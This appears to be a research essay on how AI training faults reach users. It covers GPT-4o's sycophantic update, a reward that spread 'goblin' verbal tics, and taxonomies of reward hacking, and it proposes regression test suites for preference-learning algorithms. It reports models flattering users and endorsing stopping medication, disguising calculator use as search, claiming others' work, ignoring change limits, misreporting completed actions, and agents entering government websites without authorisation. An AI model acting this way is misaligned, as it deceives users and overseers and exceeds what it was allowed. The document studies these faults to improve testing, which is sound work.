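OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each new version of the model went through before release.

1. Offline evaluations. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. Expert testing. Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it behaved. Staff called these sessions "vibe checks".
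3. Safety evaluations. These could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and seldom decided a launch.
4. A/B tests. A small number of users received the new model, and staff looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product.

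The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how testing new reward signals separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, while each of three new signals scores the agreeing answer 0.15 higher. The reference model agrees 20% of the time, the rewards add up, and $\beta = 0.1$. With the main reward alone, the optimal policy agrees 1% of the time. Adding any one of the new signals raises this to 5%, which a tester might accept. Adding all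 three raises it to 53%.

The updated model did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update.

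A suitable test would not have been hard to find. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, points to public test sets for sycophancy, including the one from Sharma's study.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. The A/B tests also had a more basic weakness, because their measures included the same kind of user rating that OpenAI had just started using as a training reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the ratings produces more flattery, and the A/B test then records an improvement. The testers' unease was the closest thing OpenAI had to a gold score separate from those ratings.

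The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Georgetown Law cites reports that the updated model endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication.

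The exact cause remains uncertain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account names several changes that each "may have played a part". Neither describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so that reward's share of the effect is unknown.

Georgetown Law lists other questions that OpenAI's account leaves unanswered, such as who approved the release, what score the model had to reach and how the company tested its fixes. The brief also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that spring. The brief has no direct evidence that the cut contributed to this failure, and longer testing might not have prevented it without a test for sycophancy.

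### Creature words from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The fault in the later case was much less harmful. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look at its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming, and their cause remained unknown.

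A few months later, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4. This time they found that the mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

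Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had accidentally created the same kind of bias towards particular words that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge.

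The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can spread such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain "goblin".
2. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
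4. The model trained on these examples becomes still more likely to use the word.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the creature mentions. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

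The evidence against the reward is stronger than the evidence about how the habit spread. A reward unaffected by the words would favour them in roughly half the datasets, well below 76.2%, although this figure doesn't show how large the advantage was. The habit also rose in parallel without the Nerdy instructions. Reinforcement learning might have spread it by itself, because the same network writes the answers with and without those instructions, or the reused answers might have spread it. Training a model without the reused answers would have helped to separate these explanations, but OpenAI did not report doing so. Here too, the company's own account is the only evidence, and outsiders can't examine the reward or the data.

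### A missing test and an inherited fault

These faults reached users in different ways. With GPT-4o, researchers knew about sycophancy in general, but nobody measured it in the finished model. A test would probably have revealed the problem, and OpenAI already had a better version, which it later restored.

GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins was easy to detect by counting words, and employees noticed it before the release, but by then it was already part of the model. Going back to GPT-5.4 would not have removed the habit, because that model had it too. Adding an instruction was quick but had a limited effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the testing document released with that model, notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than changes in training do. The same loop could pass on a flattering phrase just as easily. To keep an inherited fault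 out of the next model, developers have to find its source and clean the data before training starts.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A review at that stage is early enough to stop an inherited fault, provided that someone has traced its cause. When GPT-5.5 began training, OpenAI had known about the goblins for months but did not know about the reward that caused them.

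### Whether behaviour could block a launch

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give expert testers more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release.

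OpenAI did later test for sycophancy, and it reported the results in its August 2025 card for GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, which this time measured sycophancy directly, the main model's sycophantic answers were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, they partly measure how well training maximised its own target. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release.

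In April 2025, emotional reliance was only a research subject at OpenAI. That October, the company added evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health to its testing. A later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, did somewhat worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor. OpenAI judged the decline not statistically significant, found no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. As in 2025, the company had a warning from one kind of test and reassurance from another. The reassurance was better evidence this time because it was based on a count of bad responses rather than on users' approval, but the decline may still have been real.

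Another change adjusted scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench for answer length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that long answers can raise a model's score without being more useful. OpenAI therefore began to subtract 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and add points for shorter answers. It also recalculated the scores of earlier models.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Length-adjusted score |
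|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.1 has the best unadjusted score and the worst adjusted score. The adjustment came five months after GPT-5.1's release and about six years after OpenAI reported, in its work on summaries, that RLHF lengthens answers.

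GPT-5.1 also used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that would have caught this. Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and let the new model answer instead. They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its estimates of how often bad behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

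Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in those conversations. The creature words, such as "goblin", were spreading during the same period, but OpenAI was auditing for misaligned behaviour, and frequent use of those words doesn't obviously count. Replaying real conversations removes the need to write prompts for every fault, but someone still has to decide what to look for in the answers.

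The company also used replayed work to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 as coding agents inside OpenAI. Its GPT-5.5 card reports that the newer model was slightly more misaligned in several categories. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what it could change, and take action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misalignment was low severity. On a scale from 0 to 4, both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases and never reached 4. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was consistent with its 2025 promise to consider such faults as grounds for blocking a launch, since the promise didn't require blocking a launch over every small decline.

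OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, a month before it was due. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The second fault resembles the overeager behaviour that OpenAI had accepted at low severity in GPT-5.5. The press reports give no figures for either regression, so it is hard to tell how much worse Astra was.

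Astra is the best evidence that the promise changed something. In May 2025 OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress, and 16 months later deception was one reason it stopped a planned launch. But OpenAI was also under other pressures. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Astra's faults also concerned what an agent does and how it reports its actions, and the reasons Jain gave did not include flattery, the fault that prompted the promise.

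## Failure-mode taxonomies and what makes one outlast an algorithm

A failure-mode taxonomy sorts known faults into categories. People can use it to apply lessons from one training method to the next only if its categories still fit the new method. Researchers have sorted the faults of preference learning by the training stage where they arise, by the design choice behind them, by what the model exploits, and by whether the training score and a better measure of quality move together. Length inflation in on-policy distillation is a useful test of these schemes because Luo and colleagues reported it in April 2026, after two of the schemes had appeared, and later studies traced the same symptom to several causes.

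### Examples of specification gaming and variants of Goodhart's law

Two older collections remain useful because neither depends on a particular algorithm. One is a list of examples of specification gaming that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and colleagues compiled from many reinforcement learning systems. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, credit the list with showing that such faults recur across fields. But a list of examples helps developers only if they notice that one resembles their own system.

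In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant sorted failures by mechanism instead. They started from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise their four variants:

- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
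- Extremal: optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the proxy no longer tracks the goal.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the proxy.

Gao and colleagues used these variants to interpret their curves, classing the loss from noise in the reward model as regressional. The variants should fit any future method that optimises a score, but they are too abstract to give a developer something to measure. Ulurmak and Kurban call them "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each requires evidence of its own mechanism. A looping answer in distillation may be an extremal case, with the teacher scoring text unlike anything in its training data, but the loop alone doesn't prove it.

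### Four schemes for preference learning

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) grouped 23 problems by whether they arise from collecting human feedback, training the reward model, training the policy, or training the reward model and policy together. The researchers call 13 of the problems tractable, because better methods could solve them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, because overcoming them would take a different approach. They count loss of variety as tractable and reward hacking as fundamental. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* covers only the reward model, and divides its failures into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralisation.

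Raheja and Pochhi base their taxonomy on three design choices: the model of human preferences, how training keeps the policy near the reference model, and whether the data are fixed or newly generated. They also list six failures in a table, with a cause and a remedy for each.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) sorts by what the model exploits, and bases its categories on the proxy compression hypothesis. Suppose a list of features $z$ determines how good an answer is. An evaluator cannot measure all of them, so it computes a compressed score:

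$$r^*(x,y) = f(z;\,x,y), \qquad e(x,y) = C(z;\,x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $e$ is the evaluator's score and $C$ is the compression. If $z$ records whether an answer is correct, complete and concise, and the evaluator checks only the first two, then a concise answer and a padded one get the same score. Training favours whichever is easier to produce. According to the hypothesis, reward hacking comes from this compression, from the pressure of optimisation, and from policy and evaluator adapting to each other. The survey describes four levels of exploitation:

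1. Feature level: surface traits that go with high scores, such as length, flattery and formatting.
2. Representation level: shortcuts that look like real work, such as invented reasoning that leads to a correct answer.
3. Evaluator level: blind spots of the judge, which the policy learns to manipulate.
4. Environment level: the tests, logs or tools through which developers observe the result.

The evidence is mixed for the survey's view that these levels escalate with capability. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which more capable agents hacked their rewards more often. But in Gao's experiments, a policy five times as large overoptimised no more than the smaller one, and in the 2024 tests of DPO, the smallest models deteriorated fastest.

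*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) classifies changes between two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. It compares the reward model's score with an AI judge's score on the same prompt. Abahana tested the scheme on GPT-2-scale models with 64 prompts. The last column of the table shows the results for PPO without a KL penalty. In that setting, another 126 of the 256 changes fitted none of the table's labels.

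| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Label | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Steady | Steady | Conservative stagnation | 10 |

A sixth label, evaluator gaming, applies when two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

These labels do not depend on the algorithm, but they are sensitive to noise. The judge scored each answer once, on a scale from 1 to 10, and any change in the score counted as movement. If the two scores moved independently, each of the first four rows would have about 30 of their 120 cases. Chance could explain the difference between that and the actual split (p ≈ 0.5, if the cases are independent). Abahana's main finding was that averages hid reward hacking on individual prompts in 3 of 12 training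 settings. Noise alone could produce some of those hidden cases.

### Would a developer have known to look?

Casper's paper has no entry on long answers, although OpenAI had reported them in 2020. The closest entry is that optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking. A developer planning a distillation run could overlook it, because distillation has no human feedback and no reward model, so two of the paper's three stages seem not to apply. Sorting faults by stage makes them seem to disappear when the stage is removed. The paper also lists DPO among methods that could address problems with the policy, but a year later DPO turned out to overoptimise too. The entries on biased evaluators have lasted better because AI judges are also biased.

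Raheja and Pochhi include an entry for "length hacking", with reward model bias as the cause and length normalisation as the remedy. The entry would have prompted a developer using on-policy distillation to watch answer length, but the remedy could have made padding worse. Length normalisation there means averaging the teacher's scores over an answer, which is one of the things that reward padding.

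The proxy compression hypothesis comes closest. The survey describes "stalling tokens", repetitive thoughts and useless self-corrections that keep a reasoning model's score high. A developer who treated the teacher as an evaluator would have had reason to track repetition as well as length, and to ask what the teacher's score doesn't measure. The survey appeared in the same month as Luo's paper, so this shows that the category fits, but not that it would have given advance warning. The category doesn't fit cases where student and teacher use different end tokens. Training then penalises the student for stopping, so the student isn't exploiting anything, and a better evaluator of answer quality would not help.

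Abahana's labels would have identified the failure in some runs but not others. In Luo's runs, the teacher's average score jumped while validation accuracy fell, which is the pattern for reward hacking. Luo and colleagues saw answers become longer and more repetitive in two student models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got worse at its tasks, while Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly. If runs were judged by task accuracy and the teacher score rose in both, the first would count as reward hacking and the second as stable alignment, though both had the same fault. Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve despite severe length inflation, depending on the prompt template and the program that grades the answers.

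Abahana's early-warning model, which uses only measurements taken before a change, would not have filled the gap. It flagged 79% of the reward-hacking cases in its test data, but only one in six of its warnings was correct. Longer answers raised its estimate of the risk and repetition lowered it, even though repetition was the clearest danger sign in distillation.

### How summaries corrupt a lesson

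Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties in their introduction, but their table lists weak regularisation as the cause and recommends a stronger KL penalty. Each explanation has some experimental support, but the summary omits the conditions under which each result held. The table also lists a lack of regularisation as the cause of preference collapse, although Xiao and colleagues discuss it under the heading "Preference Collapse in KL RLHF".

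Their formula for overoptimisation under reinforcement learning has a similar problem. They credit it to Gao and write the true reward as

$$R = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - d_2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, this is $d_0 + d_1 d - d_2 d^2$, which is Gao's formula for best-of-$n$ sampling plus a constant. Gao's original formula for reinforcement learning is $d\,(a - b\log d)$, which falls more slowly after the peak. If both curves start at zero and peak at the same KL and height, then at four times that KL the survey's version predicts that the whole gain has disappeared, while Gao's predicts that 61% remains. The survey also presents its formula as a theorem, although Gao and colleagues had only fitted theirs to experimental results.

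Small errors can do similar damage. One sentence in Casper's paper appears to be missing a "not", so it says that the fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", the opposite of the paper's own definition. The same paper says that Krakovna and colleagues trained a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The experiment came from the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, and Krakovna and colleagues had included it in their collection, so anyone looking for its details would start with the wrong team.

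### What a lasting entry needs

The test suggests that each taxonomy entry should describe a symptom that developers can observe under any algorithm. The entry should also include the conditions in which researchers have and haven't seen the fault, a way to measure it, and an experiment that reproduces it. It should cite the original experiments so that readers can check a summary against them.

An entry also has to allow for several causes, because a fix for one can aggravate another. In most of the distillation studies, the teacher's scores encouraged long answers. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a case where they encouraged brief, structured ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned arithmetic word problems from both a teacher and a reward for correct final answers, but the reward's gradient was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's and overwhelmed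 it. The model began to check the same result over and over, and its reward fell to 0.072. Weakening the teacher's influence might help when its scores encourage repetition, but here it would remove the main restraint on length.

A complete entry for this fault could look like this.

| Field | Length inflation in on-policy distillation |
|---|---|
| Other names | Length explosion, repetition saturation, truncation collapse |
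| Symptom | Answers lengthen during training until most reach the token limit. Many contain a correct result early on and then repeat themselves. |
| Seen in | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and K2-Horizon students, mostly on mathematics. Base models with post-trained teachers are especially at risk. |
| Not seen in | K2-Horizon students that had already gone through midtraining or supervised fine-tuning |
| Measurement | The share of answers that hit the token limit; the share whose last 10,000 characters compress more than tenfold; the student's total probability of stopping at the end of each answer. |
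| False reassurance | Accuracy can rise while the fault develops. A high share of cut-off answers is not proof either: it was about 50% in one small student before any collapse. Look for a sudden change. |
| Reproducing experiment | Train Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode as its teacher, on the DAPO-Math-17K problems, with a limit of 7,168 tokens per answer. Repeat the run with all end tokens treated as one action. Answers should reach the limit in the first run and stay much closer to the teacher's length in the second. |
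| Control | Use a fine-tuned K2-Horizon student. Merging the end tokens should make little difference. |
| Unexplained | The K2-Horizon student that started from the pretraining checkpoint stopped ending its answers late in the run, even with the end tokens merged. |

The causes need a table of their own, since each has its own remedy.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Fix | Side effect or limit |
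|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher prefer different end tokens | The student's probability of its usual end token falls towards zero | Treat all end tokens as one action | May disrupt agents, where one token can end a message and another hand over to a tool |
| The teacher scores repetition highly | Repeated tokens score higher than others; loops and cut-off answers surge within about 30 steps | KL penalty towards the initial student, plus worked solutions | Needs a set of good solutions; with one teacher, a small late rise remained |
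| Training averages scores over the answer | The average score rises as filler with scores near zero accumulates | Clip or compress extreme scores | Weakens the incentive without removing it |
| A correctness reward drowns out the teacher | The reward's gradient is thousands of times larger than the teacher's | M3-Soft, a method that raised the final reward from 0.072 to 0.822 | A version with a hard cutoff reached only 0.488 |

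Yang and colleagues recommend checking the end tokens before blaming the algorithm, because the other explanations apply only if the student has already failed to stop. The check also takes little work, since it only requires comparing the two models' probabilities at the end of some answers. The same researchers gave the warning about agents, but they tested their fix only on single math questions.

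The entry will need revising because other researchers have linked the same symptom to falling entropy and to teachers that give poorer guidance late in a long answer. If either explanation holds up, it can become another row without changing the rest, because the symptom and the measurements do not depend on the cause.

### A list that nobody has to consult

Even an accurate taxonomy entry won't prevent a failure if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff knew about the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but no release check measured it.

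Software security has a long record with such lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of software faults that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has maintained since 2006. Its entries describe how a weakness arises, how to detect it and how to prevent it, with real examples. In MITRE's 2024 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, the top three were cross-site scripting, out-of-bounds writes and SQL injection. Programmers knew about all three before the catalogue existed, so publishing it hasn't been enough to eliminate them. But the ranking can't show how many faults the catalogue prevented, because some weakness will rank first however few faults remain.

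CWE has probably had more influence through tools than through people reading it. Many code scanners label each finding with a CWE number, so developers come across the relevant entry while fixing a fault. Some rules, such as the payment-card industry's security standard, also require developers to guard against common coding flaws. That standard has cited a ranking of CWE entries as guidance.

Preference learning could use both routes. Training software could automatically report the measurements listed in an entry and link to the entry when one of them jumps. For the compulsory route, Casper and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies using RLHF in high-stakes applications disclose details of their training to the public or to auditors, including the failures they anticipate and how they plan to monitor and correct them. The proposal leaves enforcement to later work. Auditors would also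 need to see the measurements behind each item, because a company could otherwise copy the list of known faults into its report without testing for any of them.

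## Regression test suites for training methods

A regression test checks that a known fault has not returned after a change. When programmers fix a fault in ordinary software, they write a small test that fails if the fault is present. They add it to a suite that runs automatically before they accept new code, so nobody has to remember the fault or look it up. Language models are harder to test because the same prompt can produce different answers, and few answers are simply right or wrong. Training algorithms are harder still, because every test involves training a model.

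### From software tests to language models

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted software testing to language models with a method called CheckList. Users fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three kinds of test:

- **Minimum functionality:** simple cases with known answers. A model that classifies sentiment should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative.
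- **Invariance:** changes that should make no difference, such as naming another city in a complaint about an airline.
- **Directional expectation:** changes with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its rating more positive.

CheckList uses templates to turn each idea for a test into many test cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90% to 100% of the time. Two open models, BERT and RoBERTa, had similar accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark (92.7% and 94.8%), but BERT failed 84.8% of these sentences and RoBERTa only 7.2%. CheckList needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a team can save a suite and rerun it on any later model.

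All three kinds of test apply to the faults of preference learning. A model should correct a user who states a common misconception. Its opinion of an essay should not depend on whether the user claims to have written it. A request for a brief answer should produce a shorter one. The essay and brevity tests need no reference answers, since they compare two outputs from the same model.

CheckList examines one model at a time. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) built a tool that compares each new version of a model with the last accepted one. They tested four versions of a BERT-type classifier, linked by three common updates: retraining, distillation into another model, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The tool alters each input, for example by adding a typo, and checks whether the classification responds as it should. It counts only inputs that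 both versions classified correctly in their unaltered form, so a gain in accuracy cannot hide a loss of robustness.

Alteron flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of 7,513 matched inputs that passed a test with extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The original classifier was weak, since guessing among the task's three labels would give about 33% accuracy. Distillation caused the most regressions and quantisation only one. The models tested were classifiers with fixed labels, and their outputs are much easier to check than a chatbot's answers.

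Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposed a frozen suite of important tasks and past failures for testing assistants that write free text. Whenever the model, prompt templates or document collection changed, developers would rerun the suite and compare the results with a stored baseline, a comparison Zhou calls differential evaluation. They would check for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, without requiring the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

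One new failure is poor evidence of a regression in a language model. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new version can be more accurate overall and still fail cases that the old one passed. But an average over the whole suite doesn't show which behaviour got worse. The paper therefore divides the suite into slices of related cases and compares the two versions on each slice. For preference learning, the known failures already provide suitable slices, such as answers to false beliefs or to questions that need only a one-sentence answer.

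The test software also has to stay fixed. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested learned world models, reports that revising this software changed which tests a model passed even though the model's weights stayed the same. The marking rules similarly affected Li's comparison of training methods. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points when answers had to follow an exact format, but by only 0.6 points under lenient marking.

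### Testing a model and testing an algorithm

CheckList, Alteron, and Zhou's framework all test finished models. Such tests can show that a model flatters users, but not whether the algorithm, the data, or the judge caused the flattery. They also run only after the developer has paid for the whole training run. GPT-4o's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and even a good one would have found the fault only after training.

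Testing an algorithm means training several small models with it under controlled conditions and measuring the results. These results describe a tendency of the method, so they can serve as a warning to people who plan to use it on other data.

Using more prompts makes a test of a finished model more precise. A test of a training algorithm also needs repeated training runs, because the main uncertainty is often how much the outcome varies from one run to the next. Testing a single trained model on ten thousand prompts cannot measure that variation.

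### A procedure for a new algorithm

No standard suite for preference-learning algorithms exists, but earlier experiments supply most of the parts. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix everything except the algorithm.** Choose at least two starting models of different sizes, and keep the prompts, judges and grading software the same throughout. Judges with downloadable weights are safer, because a company can change or withdraw a hosted model.
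2. **Prepare one clean dataset and several with planted faults.** A large gold model can label the clean comparisons, as in Gao's experiments. Each faulty dataset or judge then differs from the clean one in a single known way.
3. **Vary the strength of regularisation.** Use at least five values of $\beta$. The same value can mean different things in different methods, so compare methods at equal KL divergence.
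4. **Repeat each setting with at least five random seeds.** Check that the runs really differ, since a software bug made some of Li's identical.
5. **Train past the planned stopping point.** Overoptimisation and collapse often begin late in a run, sometimes after hundreds of steps of improvement.
6. **Include two comparison methods.** One is the algorithm in current use. The other is deliberately broken, for example a version of GRPO that divides by answer length. If the suite doesn't detect the known fault, it is too weak.

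The table matches each measurement to a failure and a planted fault that should cause that failure. Agreement with false beliefs needs its own measurement because no general training statistic detects it. The thresholds are suggested values for training on clean data, except in the first row, where the test is to train on random labels.

| Measurement | Failure | Planted fault | Suggested threshold for passing |
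|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own answers | Overfitting and drift | Randomly assigned labels | With random labels, no more KL than under the current method |
| Gap between proxy and gold scores | Overoptimisation | A judge that gives a bonus for particular words | Gold score ends within 2 points of its peak |
| Answer length, and share of answers cut off | Overlong answers | Longer answers win 60% of comparisons, whatever their quality | Average length within 10% of the starting model's; share cut off rises by less than 2 points |
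| Log-probability of held-out preferred answers | Likelihood displacement | Pairs of refusals with similar meanings | No fall, or a fall without a drop of 2 points or more in refusals of unsafe requests |
| Token entropy, and variety among 16 answers per prompt | Loss of variety | Questions on which preferences split 60/40 | At least 80% of the current method's variety at equal KL |
| Agreement with false beliefs | Flattery | Agreeing answers win 60% of comparisons | Rises by less than 2 points |

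Random labels contain no real preference, so a policy trained on them that moves far from the reference model is fitting noise. Random labels also recreate the apparently unanimous preferences that motivated IPO.

Tests with planted preferences should check whether the new method amplifies the bias more than the current method does at the same KL divergence. A strict limit on amplification would fail even a correct implementation, because the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective amplifies a 60/40 preference for agreement.

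The warning sign in the proxy-gold gap is a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises, whatever the size of the gap. In their experiments with rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues also recorded which items the training judge credited but the gold judge rejected, which helps show what the policy is exploiting.

A method that hardly changes the model would pass almost every row of the table, so the suite also needs a minimum gain, such as a peak gold score close to the current method's. Yang and colleagues made a similar check. When they dropped about half of the rubric items for their largest model, trained on medical questions, the average training reward fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%, so the improvement in the gold score did not come simply from slower learning.

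Final accuracy can miss problems that are visible in these logs. In Li's study, the training loss of SPPO, one of the 20 DPO variants, diverged to 84, yet its models averaged 52.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for DPO. Results also depend on the test prompts. After training on those problems, five methods differed by 19.3 points on similar ones but by less than half a point on general reasoning. The damage Yang reported appeared on benchmarks separate from the training data. A suite should therefore include both prompts that resemble the training data and prompts that don't.

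Testing an algorithm with two starting models, seven datasets (one clean and six faulty), five values of $\beta$ and five seeds takes 350 runs. Li's study used about 240 runs and 235 hours of processor time, which cost around $705. At the same average cost, 350 runs would cost about $1,000. Judges, longer runs and larger models would add to the cost, and methods that sample during training cost far more than DPO. At half a billion parameters, Li's version of GRPO cost 46 times as much as training on fixed data.

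### How many prompts and runs a test needs

Suppose the current model agrees with 2% of false beliefs and the developer wants to detect a rise to 4%. Two error rates determine how many prompts the test needs. A significance level of 5% means that, if nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm one time in 20. Power of 80% means that it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, the number of prompts for each model is about

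$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required sample size depends heavily on the starting rate and the size of the change.

| Change in failure rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |

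A regression suite needs many prompts to detect very rare faults. If a model passes all 1,140 prompts in a suite, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.01% at the same confidence takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

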